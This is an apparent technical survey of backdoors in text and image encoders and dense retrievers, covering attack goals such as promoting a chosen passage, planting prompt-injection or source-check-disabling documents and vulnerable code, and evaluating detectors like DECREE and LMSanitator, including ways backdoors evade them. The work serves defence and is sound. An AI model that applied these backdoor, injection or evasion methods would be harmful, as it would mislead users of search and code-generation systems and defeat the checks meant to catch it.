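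Trying several tasks takes a moderate amount of time. Feng and colleagues took between 19 and 66 minutes per task to train a classifier and scan it with Neural Cleanse, so a hundred tasks at the average speed would take a little over three days. But the defender would need labelled data for each task, which Feng and colleagues note may be private, and could not tell whether any of the hundred tasks contained the target.

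Training a classifier on the encoder and scanning that classifier makes the most sense for someone who plans to use the encoder for one classification task and has the data for it. They scan the classifier they will actually use, so the list of labels to scan includes the target of any backdoor aimed at one of its classes. The owner of a retriever has no such task. They could train a news topic classifier on the encoder, but a backdoor that promotes one document about a particular company might not correspond to any topic.

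### Class names as labels

With CLIP, a defender doesn't need to train a classifier at all, only to write down the names of the classes. *CLIPure* (2025) gives the rule. Let z be the embedding of an image, and let t_c be the embedding of the text "a photo of a class c", with the name of the class filled in. The predicted class is the c that gives the highest value of

cos(z, t_c)

This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples from the task. To make the predictions more stable, CLIPure follows the CLIP paper in using 80 phrasings for each class and averages their embeddings to get t_c.

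*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* points out that the text embeddings of the class names act as the weights of a linear classifier, and that the text encoder can be seen as a network that generates those weights. Once someone supplies the names, the classifier exists and a scanner can go through them one by one. Feng and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they say that existing scanners cannot be applied in this setting because there is no classifier to scan.

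*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does this for CLIP models that have gone through prompt tuning, which replaces the words around the class names with vectors trained for a particular task. It reconstructs a trigger for each class, detects whether the model has a backdoor and identifies the target class, all without images from the task itself. Across ten datasets and four attacks, it did significantly better than adapted versions of Neural Cleanse and another scanner that reconstructs triggers. This is good evidence that a list of names can replace a classifier's output layer.

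However, the list in these experiments comes with the task. Someone tunes the prompts for a particular set of classes, the attacker picks a target from that set, and the defender scans the same set. The backdoor also works differently from one in an encoder. *CLIP-Inspector* explains that it mainly moves the text embeddings of the classes, while the image embedding stays almost the same.

A retriever for text has no agreed set of names. The defender could write some, such as "medicine", "sport" and "finance", and assign each query to the closest one. But the names would have to cover whatever the attacker chose, which can be much narrower than a topic. In the toy retriever, with names at 0°, 45° and 90°, the scan could at best report that queries with the trigger go to the 90° name, which the attacker never chose. Adding names makes a miss less likely, but the defender can never know that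 the list is complete.

### Every document as a class

The defender could use the documents in the index as labels instead of inventing classes. For each document, the scanner would look for the smallest trigger that makes nearly all queries return that document first, and then check whether one document needs a much smaller trigger than the rest. If the attacker wants to promote a document already in the index, this list of labels includes the target.

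The number of documents makes the scan very slow. *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025) uses the same 21 million Wikipedia passages as Karpukhin and colleagues. The searches would take about 243 days at one second per passage, and nearly ten years at the 14.6 seconds per label that Wang and colleagues needed for their face-recognition model. Karpukhin and colleagues mention collections as large as billions of documents, and a billion one-second searches would take about 32 years. A defender could shorten this by dividing the work among many processors and stopping the searches early.

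More computing power wouldn't reduce the false alarms. If the trigger sizes for clean passages follow a normal distribution, the usual cut-off of two standard deviations would flag about 2.3% of those passages by chance, or roughly 480,000, and someone would have to find the one real target among the flagged passages.

The defender could raise the threshold to about 5.3 standard deviations, so as to expect only about one false alarm in 21 million. But the backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 labels had an anomaly index of only 3.91, so the stricter threshold would have missed it. The assumption of a normal distribution also matters much more here than with ten or a thousand labels, because very few clean documents lie that far out, and a small error in the shape of the distribution could change their number by a large factor.

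A retriever can also return several documents for one query. A classifier assigns an image to one class, so a trigger that works for one label fails for the others. If the toy retriever returns the top two documents, a triggered query returns the ones at 200° and 90°, and a scanner that counts any returned document as a success would find that the trigger works for both. With the top 20, one trigger could count as a success for 20 documents, most of which the attacker did not target. Counting only the first document avoids this, but then the scan can miss a backdoor that only needs to get its document into the results.

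The scan's results would also go out of date. Each new document needs its own search and can change the results for existing documents by ranking above them. When the user of the toy retriever deletes the document at 200°, the list no longer includes the place the trigger leads to. The scan could then find nothing worse than an easy route to 90°, but the backdoor would work again as soon as a document appeared near 200°.

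### Relevant and not relevant

A defender could treat the retriever as a classifier that takes a query and a document and decides whether the document is relevant. This is close to how contrastive training works, since it uses matching and non-matching pairs. The list would then have only two labels, relevant and not relevant, which is the shortest list possible. Unlike a list of topics or documents, it would not change with the collection.

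Neural Cleanse's outlier test cannot work with two labels. A fixed threshold would solve that, but the labels themselves are a harder problem. Suppose we turn the toy retriever into a classifier of query-document pairs by counting a document as relevant when its similarity to the query is at least 0.7. Two queries and four documents make eight pairs. Without the trigger, four are relevant: the query at 5° with the documents at 0° and 45°, and the query at 85° with those at 45° and 90°. The trigger makes all four irrelevant and makes the document at 200° relevant to both queries. Because it changes pairs in both directions, neither label is the target label.

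Searching for a trigger for each label in turn does not help much. For "relevant", the scanner would need a trigger that makes a query relevant to every document, and no point on the circle has a similarity of 0.7 to documents at both 0° and 200°. For "not relevant", the backdoor changes all four relevant pairs to "not relevant", but so would any change that garbles the query badly enough, even in a clean retriever. The scanner would need a baseline for how small such a change normally is before flagging one as suspicious, and with only two labels there are no other classes to provide it.

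The threshold of 0.7 causes further trouble because retrieval depends on the order of the scores. Suppose a retriever uses the dot product, and all the document vectors have the same component along some direction. Moving a query along this direction adds the same amount to every score. If the amount is large enough, every document passes the threshold and counts as "relevant", but the retriever returns the same documents as before, so a scanner would report a trigger that has no effect. Conversely, a document can move from second place to first while its score falls, if the top document's score falls further.

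The two labels do match one kind of damage, the loss of documents that should have come up. To measure how often a particular trigger hides the right documents, a defender needs to know which documents those are, and a record of past queries with the documents that answered them might be enough. But a scanner can't use that record to decide where to look for the trigger, because the direction away from the right document is different for every query.

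Xu and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to retrievers without using labels. Their version searches for a single trigger for the whole retriever, then scores each question by how closely its words match that trigger. They state that this method finds query patterns associated with a trigger and omits the original test for anomalies among class labels.

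## What a retriever backdoor aims at

A classifier backdoor of the kind Neural Cleanse looks for aims to send every triggered input to one target label. Researchers have built retriever backdoors with at least six goals. The trigger can send every triggered query to one point in embedding space, to one document, or to any document with a certain mark. It can also push queries away from the documents that answer them. Other backdoors work only for queries about one topic, or only for a few queries the attacker chose in advance.

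### Landing near a document and retrieving it

Let x be a query, x ⊕ t the same query with the trigger t, and TopK(x) the set of k documents that the retriever returns for x. Moving a triggered query close to a document d* does not guarantee that the retriever returns d*. That requires

fewer than k documents d with s(x ⊕ t, d) > s(x ⊕ t, d*)

where s is the retriever's score. Xu and colleagues point out that a backdoor has to move documents across the boundary between the last result returned and the first one left out. Its success therefore depends on the competing passages as well as on whether the model recognises the trigger.

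Suppose the retriever ranks by cosine similarity and the triggered query lands at an angle α from d*. Any document that outranks d* must be less than α from the query, and so less than 2α from d*. If fewer than k other documents are that close to d*, the retriever is certain to return it. For example, if the query lands 20° from d* (a similarity of 0.94) and d* has no neighbours within 40°, then d* ranks first. But if another document lies 15° from d* in the direction of the query, it is 5° from the query (a similarity of 0.996) and ranks above d*. Near neighbours like this are common in a large collection, where a passage about one cathedral is surrounded by passages about many others.

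A retriever can also return a document that is far from the query if no other document is closer, as the toy retriever did after its user deleted a document. Two triggered queries can therefore return the same document without being close to each other. Because the suspect model also embeds the documents, a backdoor can bring a query and a document together by moving the document's embedding. A defender who measures only how the query embeddings move would miss this.

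### One vector

The simplest target is a single vector v, with

f(x ⊕ t) ≈ v for every input x

where f is the encoder. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, use the name "all-to-one" for a backdoor that needs only the trigger, whatever the input. In an image encoder, the vector can come from a reference image. The encoder that Feng and colleagues scanned was of this type, with a photograph of the digit "one" as the reference, and Neural Cleanse flagged it only through a classifier for house numbers.

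In a language model, the attacker can pick a vector that doesn't correspond to any particular text. Such a backdoor is task-agnostic, meaning the attacker doesn't need to know what later users will do with the model. If someone trains a classifier on the model's output, triggered texts will tend to fall into the same class, but the attacker can't be sure in advance which one.

If every triggered input has a cosine similarity of at least c to the same vector v, then triggered inputs must also be close to each other. Any two of them have a similarity of at least 2c² − 1, which is about 0.81 for c = 0.95. The trigger alone causes this, so the attacker doesn't need to add any documents.

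When a backdoor moves triggered queries close to a vector v, the results depend on which documents in the index are near v. If v is the embedding of a document in the index, triggered queries will probably return that document. If v is far from every document, they will return whichever are closest, which ruins the search but doesn't promote any particular document. An attacker who wants to deliver a specific message needs a document near v that also outscores its neighbours.

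### One existing document

Here the attacker picks a document d* that is already in the index and wants

d* ∈ TopK(x ⊕ t) for every query x

Xu and colleagues tested this on agentic search, where a language model searches repeatedly before answering. Their trigger was the word "author" and their target was a Wikipedia passage about Pavia Cathedral. They used two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, and 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a trivia test set, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents. Each search returned three passages. In the table, F1 measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct answer, from 0 to 100. All figures are for the backdoored retrievers.

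| Test set and retriever | Clean questions that returned the target | Triggered questions that returned the target | F1, clean | F1, triggered | Searches per question, clean | Searches per question, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 57.0 | 28.1 | 2.22 | 3.00 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 2.7% | 99.9% | 56.6 | 26.5 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 2.2% | 100.0% | 71.2 | 48.7 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
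| TriviaQA, Contriever | 1.8% | 99.9% | 71.5 | 46.3 | 1.61 | 2.56 |

Between 99.8% and 100% of triggered questions returned the target passage in every round of searching, and that passage ranked first in more than 99.7% of the rounds. The trigger could persist because this system adds the user's original question to each new query that the language model writes. The new queries still change which passages the target must outrank. These results come from a single target passage, and another passage with closer neighbours might be harder to promote.

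The attacker doesn't have to change the victim's document collection, but does need to know that it contains the target. This is easy when the victim indexes public documents such as Wikipedia or technical documentation.

Questions without the trigger could help a defender find the target passage. The original retrievers never returned the Pavia Cathedral passage for any of the 1,000 questions in either test set, but the backdoored ones returned it for 18 to 27 of them without the trigger. Very few passages in a large collection should come up for 2% of unrelated questions, so a defender could count how often each passage appears in the results for ordinary queries, without knowing the trigger or testing every passage as a target. Clean retrievers may also return some passages unusually often, so the defender would need to know what is normal. An attacker could also try to train the backdoor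 to return the target less often when the trigger is absent.

The triggered queries are probably embedded in one region, since the same passage ranks first for nearly all of them. But rankings alone don't show how small that region is.

### One document for a chosen topic

A backdoor can also activate on a subject instead of a word or pattern. The attacker chooses a topic T and a document d*, and wants

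d* ∈ TopK(x) for every query x about T

Clop and Teglia (2024) built a backdoor of this kind in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*. According to Xu and colleagues, it makes the retriever return a fixed document for queries about a selected topic. The document contains a prompt injection, which is text meant to instruct the language model that reads it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* that the attacker does this by compromising the retriever's fine-tuning.

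Closeness between embeddings is weak evidence of this kind of backdoor, because a good encoder already places queries about one topic near one another and should return documents about that topic. The backdoor is unusual in making many different questions about the topic return the same document. A search for a trigger that works on any query could find a word that changes the subject to T, but such words also change the results of a clean retriever. As with partial backdoors in classifiers, a defender would have to test groups of inputs separately, but a retriever has no predefined list of groups.

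The attacker also has to get the document into the collection, since ordinary collections are unlikely to contain a suitable prompt injection. *TrojanRAG* (2024), a related attack that links several triggers to malicious texts, has the same requirement. Xu and colleagues note that its triggers can be particular words or broader meanings. The attack worked with various retrievers and language models, and the systems still handled normal queries well.

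### Any document that carries a mark

In some attacks, the target is a property that many documents can share. Let M be the set of documents that carry the mark. The attacker wants

TopK(x ⊕ t) to contain at least one document from M

In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used grammar errors as both the trigger in the query and the mark in the documents. They trained the same type of retriever as Karpukhin and colleagues and searched the same 21 million Wikipedia passages. They added grammar errors to 10,000 randomly chosen passages, 0.048% of the collection. An attack succeeded if at least one of these passages appeared in the top k.

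| Test set | Top 5, correct queries | Top 5, queries with errors | Top 50, correct queries | Top 50, queries with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 18.9% | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| WebQuestions | 0.3% | 12.5% | 3.7% | 35.3% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.4% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 31.1% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 41.9% | 4.7% | 73.5% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 52.2% | 6.1% | 74.0% |

A random choice of 50 passages would include a marked one a little over 2% of the time. A clean retriever returned one in its top 50 for 1.6% to 2.2% of correct queries, so it did no more than chance to surface them. The backdoored retriever returned marked passages slightly more often than chance for correct queries, and much more often when the query contained errors.

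Most triggered queries stayed near their original subject instead of all moving to one place. On Natural Questions, the passage with the right answer was in the top five for 67.4% of error-free queries and 47.9% of queries with errors, and in the top 50 for 72.5% of queries with errors. The model seems to have learned to match queries with passages based on shared errors as well as shared meaning.

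The backdoor's strength also depended on training choices outside the attacker's control. With 128 hard negatives and no in-batch negatives, the top-50 success rate on WebQuestions rose from 35.3% to 82.7%. But marked passages also appeared for 40.9% of the correct queries, which would make the attack much easier to notice.

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe VenomRACG, an attack on retrievers that find example code for a language model to use. The attack makes the retriever favour any code that contains a particular name, such as a variable name, when the query contains a common word such as "file". (They call the word the target and the name the trigger, but here the word is the trigger and the name is the mark.) The attacker plants code that has both the mark and a security flaw.

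The planted code made up only about 0.05% of the knowledge base, but it appeared in the top five results in 51.29% of cases, compared with about 1% for an earlier method. More than 40% of the code that GPT-4o and DeepSeek then wrote in the targeted cases was vulnerable. The 51.29% result is for an attacker who knows what is in the knowledge base, but the success rate was similar when the attacker had to rely on public data.

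Both attacks need marked documents in the collection as well as a trigger in the query. The attacker can add these documents or rely on ones that already carry the mark. If a defender scans the retriever on a collection without marked documents, even the exact trigger won't promote anything. Many ordinary collections contain grammar errors, so a backdoor like the one Long and colleagues trained might also promote innocent documents. In that case, a defender looking for one target document would find many that share little besides grammar errors.

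### No common target

A backdoor can damage search without promoting anything in particular. Let D⁺(x) be the documents that support the right answer to x. The attacker wants

TopK(x ⊕ t) to contain as few documents from D⁺(x) as possible

Xu and colleagues trained such a backdoor by giving each triggered query its own unhelpful passage as the target. They tested three triggers ("author", "how" and "##") with the same two retrievers and test sets as before. The triggers lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. With E5, F1 fell from 54–56 to about 25 on HotpotQA, and from about 72 to 47–52 on TriviaQA. Without a trigger, the backdoor changed F1 by at most 1.92 points, so a user who only checked answer quality would probably not notice it.

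Users can also set off this backdoor by accident. Xu and colleagues tested 90 questions that already contained the word "author", such as questions about who wrote a book, and F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retriever. The word occurs in about 0.8% of TriviaQA questions, so a system with many users would regularly receive questions containing it.

F1 measures the final answer, which can be right even when the retriever returns a bad passage. The language model can ignore that passage, find the right one in a later search, or answer from what it learned in training. This probably explains part of the difference between the test sets. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger losses on HotpotQA to its need for evidence from several documents.

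Another backdoor was trained to prolong the search. It favours passages associated with the language model continuing to search, and these differ from one query to another. At the strongest of three settings, the trigger increased the number of searches by 78% to 88% and the time to an answer by 80% to 126%, while F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. Longer searches are not specific to this goal, since the Pavia Cathedral backdoor also added nearly one search per question without being trained to do so.

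These goals don't require triggered queries to end up close together, since each can retrieve a different passage. The triggered queries may still have something in common. Before Xu and colleagues disguised the backdoor, a detector based on the main direction of variation among query embeddings separated triggered questions from clean ones almost perfectly. The trigger is enough without the attacker adding documents.

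### Chosen inputs

Some backdoors affect only inputs that the attacker has chosen. For a retriever, the attacker has a set of pairs (x₁, d₁), …, (xₙ, dₙ) and wants

dᵢ ∈ TopK(xᵢ) for each pair, with other queries unaffected

Face recognition provides a simpler version. Unnervik and colleagues trained what they call one-to-one backdoors, which make the system recognise one person, the impostor, as another, the victim, when the impostor's photograph contains the trigger. In their example, Bruce Lee is the impostor and Rowan Atkinson the victim. The system accepts two photographs as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below 0.25. The distance between the two men's photographs is 1.32 without the trigger and 0.19 with a checkerboard pattern on Lee's. Lee's triggered photograph is 0.87 from his normal one, so the system no longer recognises him as Lee.

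Here an embedding only has to land in the right region, because the system compares the distance with a fixed threshold and not with other faces' scores. But the trigger moves only the impostor's photographs to the victim's region, so a defender who tried the correct trigger on other people's faces might see nothing unusual.

These backdoors had an average success rate of 98.74% with a large checkerboard trigger and 39.35% with a small square. Some networks learned the small-square backdoor, while others mostly failed to. Unnervik and colleagues kept only networks that reached 80% on every measure, which left 23 with the large trigger and 6 with the small one.

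Liu and colleagues' CAREAttack is a similar attack on retrievers, but the chosen question itself activates the backdoor, with no separate trigger. They gave each question five target passages and counted how many appeared in the top five results. The passages could already be in the collection, or the attacker could add them.

| Test set | Target passages in the top five, original retriever | Target passages in the top five, edited retriever |
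|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.93 |
| MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.84 |
| HotpotQA | 4.72 | 5.00 |

These are averages over 100 questions per test set. The final counts overstate the backdoor's effect because the original retriever already returned many of the target passages. The backdoor added only 0.28 passages per question on HotpotQA, compared with 2.97 on MS MARCO.

In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) edited a retriever to return a planted instruction for chosen questions. The instruction tells the language model not to check the retrieved text against its own knowledge. They found that ordinary prompts asking the model to check its sources reduced the average success rate of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. The edited retriever returned the instruction for all the chosen questions, and its performance on BEIR, a standard set of retrieval tests, changed by less than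 1%. The attack made GPT-4o mini give the attacker's answer to 94% of the chosen questions from Natural Questions.

DisarmRAG requires adding documents, because the planted instruction has to be in the collection. Its training also penalises changes to the embeddings of the chosen questions, so most of the change should be in the embedding of the planted instruction. A defender who checked whether the embeddings of suspicious queries had changed might find little, even if they checked one of the chosen questions.

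Classifiers can have backdoors for chosen inputs too. In *CLEAR*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues studied models that misclassify one specific image without any trigger, such as a photograph of a car that the model labels "cat". Neural Cleanse failed to detect these backdoors even though "cat" was on its list of labels. The patterns it recovered looked like those from clean models, because no small change would send all images to the target class. This kind of scan therefore needs a trigger that works on many inputs as well as a list of targets. Zhu and colleagues' own detector still tries each class as the target, but it looks for small pockets in the boundaries between classes instead of a trigger.

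### What a scanner could search for

The six goals leave different uses of the target label intact.

| Attacker's goal | What the search could aim for | What the defender would have to list | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | All inputs moving to the same place | Nothing | Triggered embeddings are close together |
| One existing document | The same document for all queries | Documents in the index | A query returns the document |
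| One document for a topic | The same document for one group of queries | Topics and documents | A query on the topic returns the document |
| Documents with a mark | Queries moving toward marked documents | Possible marks | A query returns a marked document |
| No common target | Queries losing their right documents | Nothing | The right documents drop out of the results |
| Chosen inputs | A match between one input and one target | Pairs of inputs and targets | The chosen pair matches |

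If the target is an existing document, a defender who can test enough documents can use the target as a scanner uses a label, including to identify what the attacker chose. If the target is instead a single vector, the defender doesn't know which vector it is but can still require all inputs to map to the same one.

When there is no common target, the correct labels matter more than the target label. The defender then has to tell a backdoor from text that merely garbles the query, which is also the difficulty with the labels "relevant" and "not relevant".

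If a scan finds no trigger that sends all queries to one place, that is evidence against a single-vector backdoor, but it is little evidence against a backdoor meant to scatter queries or respond only to a few chosen questions.

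## Agreement among triggered inputs as a substitute

A scanner can search for a trigger without knowing the target vector by looking for a small change that gives different inputs similar embeddings. If a backdoor sends every triggered input to one vector, images of a cat and a truck will have nearly the same embedding once the trigger is added. Feng and colleagues built DECREE, a scanner for image encoders, on this idea. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to language models.

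### The dense region

Feng and colleagues first computed the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images for each of two encoders trained on that dataset, one clean and one backdoored.

| Encoder | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The trigger made the embeddings almost identical in the backdoored encoder, but in the clean encoder it raised their similarity only a little, and images of different classes stayed apart. Feng and colleagues call the place where triggered images gather a dense area and compare it to the target label of a classifier backdoor. In their plots it lies among the clusters of clean images, so they expect that a small change can move any clean image into it. A clean encoder has no such area, so making its embeddings agree should take a much larger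 change.

The size of the change to the images matters because a large enough change makes their embeddings agree in any encoder. For example, covering every image with the same picture gives their embeddings a similarity of 1.

### How DECREE searches

DECREE describes a trigger by a mask m and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, and x′ again stands for an image x with the trigger added. For a batch of N images, the average similarity over all pairs is

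A = (1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q cos( f(x′ₚ), f(x′_q) )

where f is the encoder and p and q each run over the whole batch. DECREE looks for the mask with the smallest sum |m| for which A is above 0.99. The formula contains no candidate label, so one search covers every possible destination.

This condition is strict. If every embedding has length one, A equals the squared length of their average vector, so A exceeds 0.99 only if that vector is longer than about 0.995. That length is also the images' mean cosine similarity to the average vector, so a typical triggered image lies within about 6° of a direction that nobody specified in advance. The search therefore also estimates the target embedding. The owner of a retriever could look up which documents lie near it, although Feng and colleagues use only the size of the trigger.

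To turn that size into a verdict, they divide it by the size of the largest possible input:

ratio = |m| / (largest sum of pixel values that an input can have)

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each at most 1, and the mask counts once for each of the three colours. A 10-by-10-pixel patch that fully replaces the original pixels has a size of 300 and a ratio of 300/3,072, or 0.098. DECREE reports a backdoor when the ratio is below 0.1.

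The fixed cut-off replaces the comparison with other labels that Neural Cleanse uses to establish a normal trigger size. Feng and colleagues divide the trigger's size by the largest size possible for the input, so that they can use the same cut-off for images of 32 and 224 pixels a side. They support the value of 0.1 with a test of triggers that covered between 2.4% and 19.1% of the image. The recovered triggers had ratios of 0.012 to 0.049, because an encoder learns only part of the trigger. Triggers much larger than those tested would be easy to notice. The margin is narrower for clean encoders, which had ratios between 0.11 and 0.19 in the examples that Feng and colleagues show.

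The search needs no labels and few images. The ratio for a backdoored encoder was 0.037 with 1,000 images and 0.034 with 50. The images can also come from another dataset, since STL-10 photographs were enough to separate clean encoders trained on CIFAR-10 from backdoored ones. Feng and colleagues explain that this works because the backdoor ties the trigger to the target regardless of the underlying image. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds, compared with 2 to 10 minutes for Neural Cleanse or ABS, excluding the time to train the classifier they scan.

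### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. The attack targets were a "priority" road sign, the digit "one" and a truck. In most of the backdoored encoders, the target was a single image. In 36 others, all CLIP models, it was a set of captions made by putting "priority", "one" or "truck" into 18 phrases such as "a blurry photo of a …".

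| Attack target | Found, image as target | Found, captions as target | Accuracy, including clean encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Priority" sign | 99 of 99 | 12 of 12 | 99.1% |
| Digit "one" | 99 of 99 | 9 of 12 | 97.7% |
| Truck | 99 of 99 | 12 of 12 | 99.1% |

DECREE found 330 of the 333 backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean encoders. However, the backdoors it was tested on were strong. Where the target was an image, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose attack success rate was at least 99%.

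All three misses were CLIP models with the word "one" in their target captions. Counting the 12 clean CLIP models, accuracy in that setting was 87.5%, the lowest in the study. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the target having several instances. "A picture of truck" and "a nice photo of truck" have similar but not identical embeddings, so triggered images cluster less tightly than they do when the target is a single image.

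This kind of target is a region, which makes it harder to find. Suppose triggered images have a mean similarity of 0.95 to the centre of the region. By the formula for A, their average similarity to one another is then about 0.90, far above the 0.24 for ordinary images but below the required 0.99. The search has to enlarge its trigger until it overrides the remaining differences, and the ratio can end up above the cut-off.

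The explanation is plausible, but three encoders are not much evidence for it. DECREE found every backdoor with the "priority" and "truck" targets, which were also sets of captions. Feng and colleagues add that a slightly higher cut-off would separate clean and backdoored encoders in the caption setting. To choose that cut-off, a defender would have to know that the target was a set of captions, and using a higher cut-off everywhere would risk more false alarms.

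The tests also included backdoors trained to keep triggered images apart from one another while still reaching the target. The figures are averages over ten encoders per setting.

| Weight on keeping triggered images apart | Attack success rate | DECREE ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 |

Spreading out the embeddings of triggered images let the backdoor evade DECREE but also made it less reliable, because the attack needed a downstream classifier to put those images in one class. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly achieve both evasion and reliability. An undetected backdoor that works 70% of the time could still do a lot of damage.

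### Image-wide triggers and poisoned training data

DECREE penalises the size of the mask, so it favours small patches. Feng and colleagues state that it may fail on pervasive triggers, which change the whole image slightly. The CTRL backdoor has such a trigger, and its ratio was about 0.23, well above the cut-off. Feng and colleagues also tried two other image-wide triggers, borrowed from attacks on classifiers, but these hardly worked on encoders, with success rates near 10%. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, however, CTRL's success rate was between 36% and 82%.

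Zheng and colleagues also report that DECREE is only about 50% accurate on attacks that only poison the training data, such as CTRL and SSL-Backdoor. If half the encoders in a test are clean, a scanner that never flags anything gets the same score. Feng and colleagues had also failed to detect SSL-Backdoor, and attributed this to the attack's success rate of under 10%, which was outside the range they designed for. The low success rate can't be the whole explanation, because the SSL-Backdoor encoders that Zheng and colleagues trained had success rates of 32% to 48%.

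The attacker's control over training probably matters more. An attacker who controls training can directly push triggered images of every kind toward one vector, while one who can only poison the data adds the trigger to some images of the target class and relies on ordinary training to link the trigger to that class. Zheng and colleagues note that, with poisoning alone, adding the trigger to other images does not consistently produce similar embeddings. A better search would not be enough then, because the agreement that DECREE looks for is weak even when the defender has the right trigger.

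*InverTune* (2025), a defense for CLIP models, extends the search by looking for triggers directly in the embedding space, and is meant to reconstruct image-wide triggers as well as patches. That would help with the shape of the trigger, but it wouldn't make the embeddings of weakly connected images agree. *Poison-then-Hide* tries to evade the search by hiding a backdoor until someone fine-tunes the encoder. In its tests, DECREE flagged none of the five models with hidden backdoors, the five fine-tuned models or the ten clean models.

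### Why text triggers are hard to search for

Feng and colleagues do not handle text triggers, because a search cannot change words in small steps as it changes pixels. A search can gradually change the vectors that a language model uses to represent words, but real words occupy only scattered points in that space. Wei and colleagues explain that optimising the vectors directly usually either fails to converge or ends at a point that corresponds to no word. They also tried PICCOLO, a scanner that works with the probability of each word being in the trigger, on 12 language models with six backdoors each. PICCOLO needs target labels, so they first trained a four-topic news classifier on each model and ran five searches per topic. Only 8 of the 240 searches converged, and none found a real trigger.

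Scanners for classifiers have similar trouble. Li and colleagues compared several earlier methods with their own. The earlier methods recovered a one-token trigger only in some settings, and they trailed by much more on a three-token trigger. According to *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), none of the earlier trigger searches it reviews had been shown to find the attacker's actual trigger.

### Searching for the output vector

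Wei and colleagues search for the output vector that a trigger produces, without recovering the trigger words. They study task-agnostic backdoors in models such as BERT and RoBERTa, where the attacker has chosen an output vector for each trigger. Their tests showed two signs of such a backdoor. Adding a trigger moved a sentence's output much further than adding any of 200 other words, and 200 different sentences with the same trigger had nearly identical outputs.

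LMSanitator inserts seven adjustable vectors at a random position among the word vectors of a text. Because these vectors don't have to match real words, the search can change them smoothly. If p stands for the inserted vectors and x for a text, the search lowers

loss = −distance( f(x ⊕ p), f(x) ) + diversity of f(x ⊕ p) across texts + 0.5 × closeness to vectors already found

The distance is the mean squared difference between the model's outputs with and without p. The diversity term measures how much the outputs for different texts still vary, so lowering it makes them agree. The last term pushes later searches away from vectors already found, since attackers of this type often plant several. Wei and colleagues planted six per model. The formula doesn't penalize trigger size, but the number of inserted vectors is fixed.

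In RoBERTa-large with one planted vector, the search converged only about once in 20 attempts, so LMSanitator restarts it 30 times from different points when checking a model.

LMSanitator then discards a candidate if the inserted vectors contain values outside the range found in real word vectors, because an extreme input can cause strange outputs even in a clean model. It also discards a candidate if the outputs moved a long way but still differ from text to text, which happens in clean models too. If any candidate remains, it reports a backdoor.

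A defender who wants to keep using the model can then watch for inputs whose outputs are close to a vector on the list. LMSanitator compares only the signs of the numbers in the output with those of each listed vector. If at least 80% match, it treats the text as triggered and removes words until the match disappears. Triggered texts usually matched on more than 90% of signs and clean ones on fewer than 70%. This works best if the weights stay the same after the scan. Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator for prompt-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model unchanged.

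*BackdoorIDS* (2026) also checks inputs, but for image encoders and without a list of vectors. It gradually masks more of an image and tracks the embedding. For a triggered image, the embeddings stay close together at first, then jump once the mask covers the trigger. A clean image's embedding changes smoothly. The test compares versions of one image, so the defender doesn't need to know the embeddings of other triggered images.

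### LMSanitator's results

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator against four kinds of attack on 960 models. It classified 92.8% of the models correctly, missing 40 of the 480 backdoored ones and wrongly flagging 29 of the 480 clean ones.

| Model | Backdoored models missed, of 120 | Clean models flagged, of 120 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 27 | 8 | 85% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0 | 13 | 95% |
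| BERT-large | 8 | 8 | 93% |
| BERT-base | 5 | 0 | 98% |

Most of the misses were in RoBERTa-large, where the search has more trouble converging. More restarts would find more backdoors, but Wei and colleagues recommend fewer restarts for small models, where false alarms are the bigger problem.

In a test of how many planted vectors the search could find, 1,000 searches on each of 42 backdoored models found 239 of the 252. The search also found 11 of the 12 planted vectors in two backdoored models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face. Some searches returned vectors that nobody had planted. These seem to be mixtures of planted vectors, since inserting two triggers into one text produced an output much like one of the unplanted vectors.

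The defender needs only 2,000 ordinary sentences and no labels, but setting the thresholds takes more work. Wei and colleagues set them by building five backdoored models of each type, using one of the attacks they later tested. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* criticises most of the earlier detectors it reviews for relying on models already known to be clean or backdoored. A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to build such models or accept thresholds that may not fit.

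Like Feng and colleagues, Wei and colleagues tested backdoors trained to spread out their triggered outputs. The table shows one of the two attacks they changed this way, on RoBERTa-base models that sorted news into four topics.

| Weight on spreading outputs | Triggered texts misclassified | Triggered texts given the trigger's usual class | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
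| 5 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
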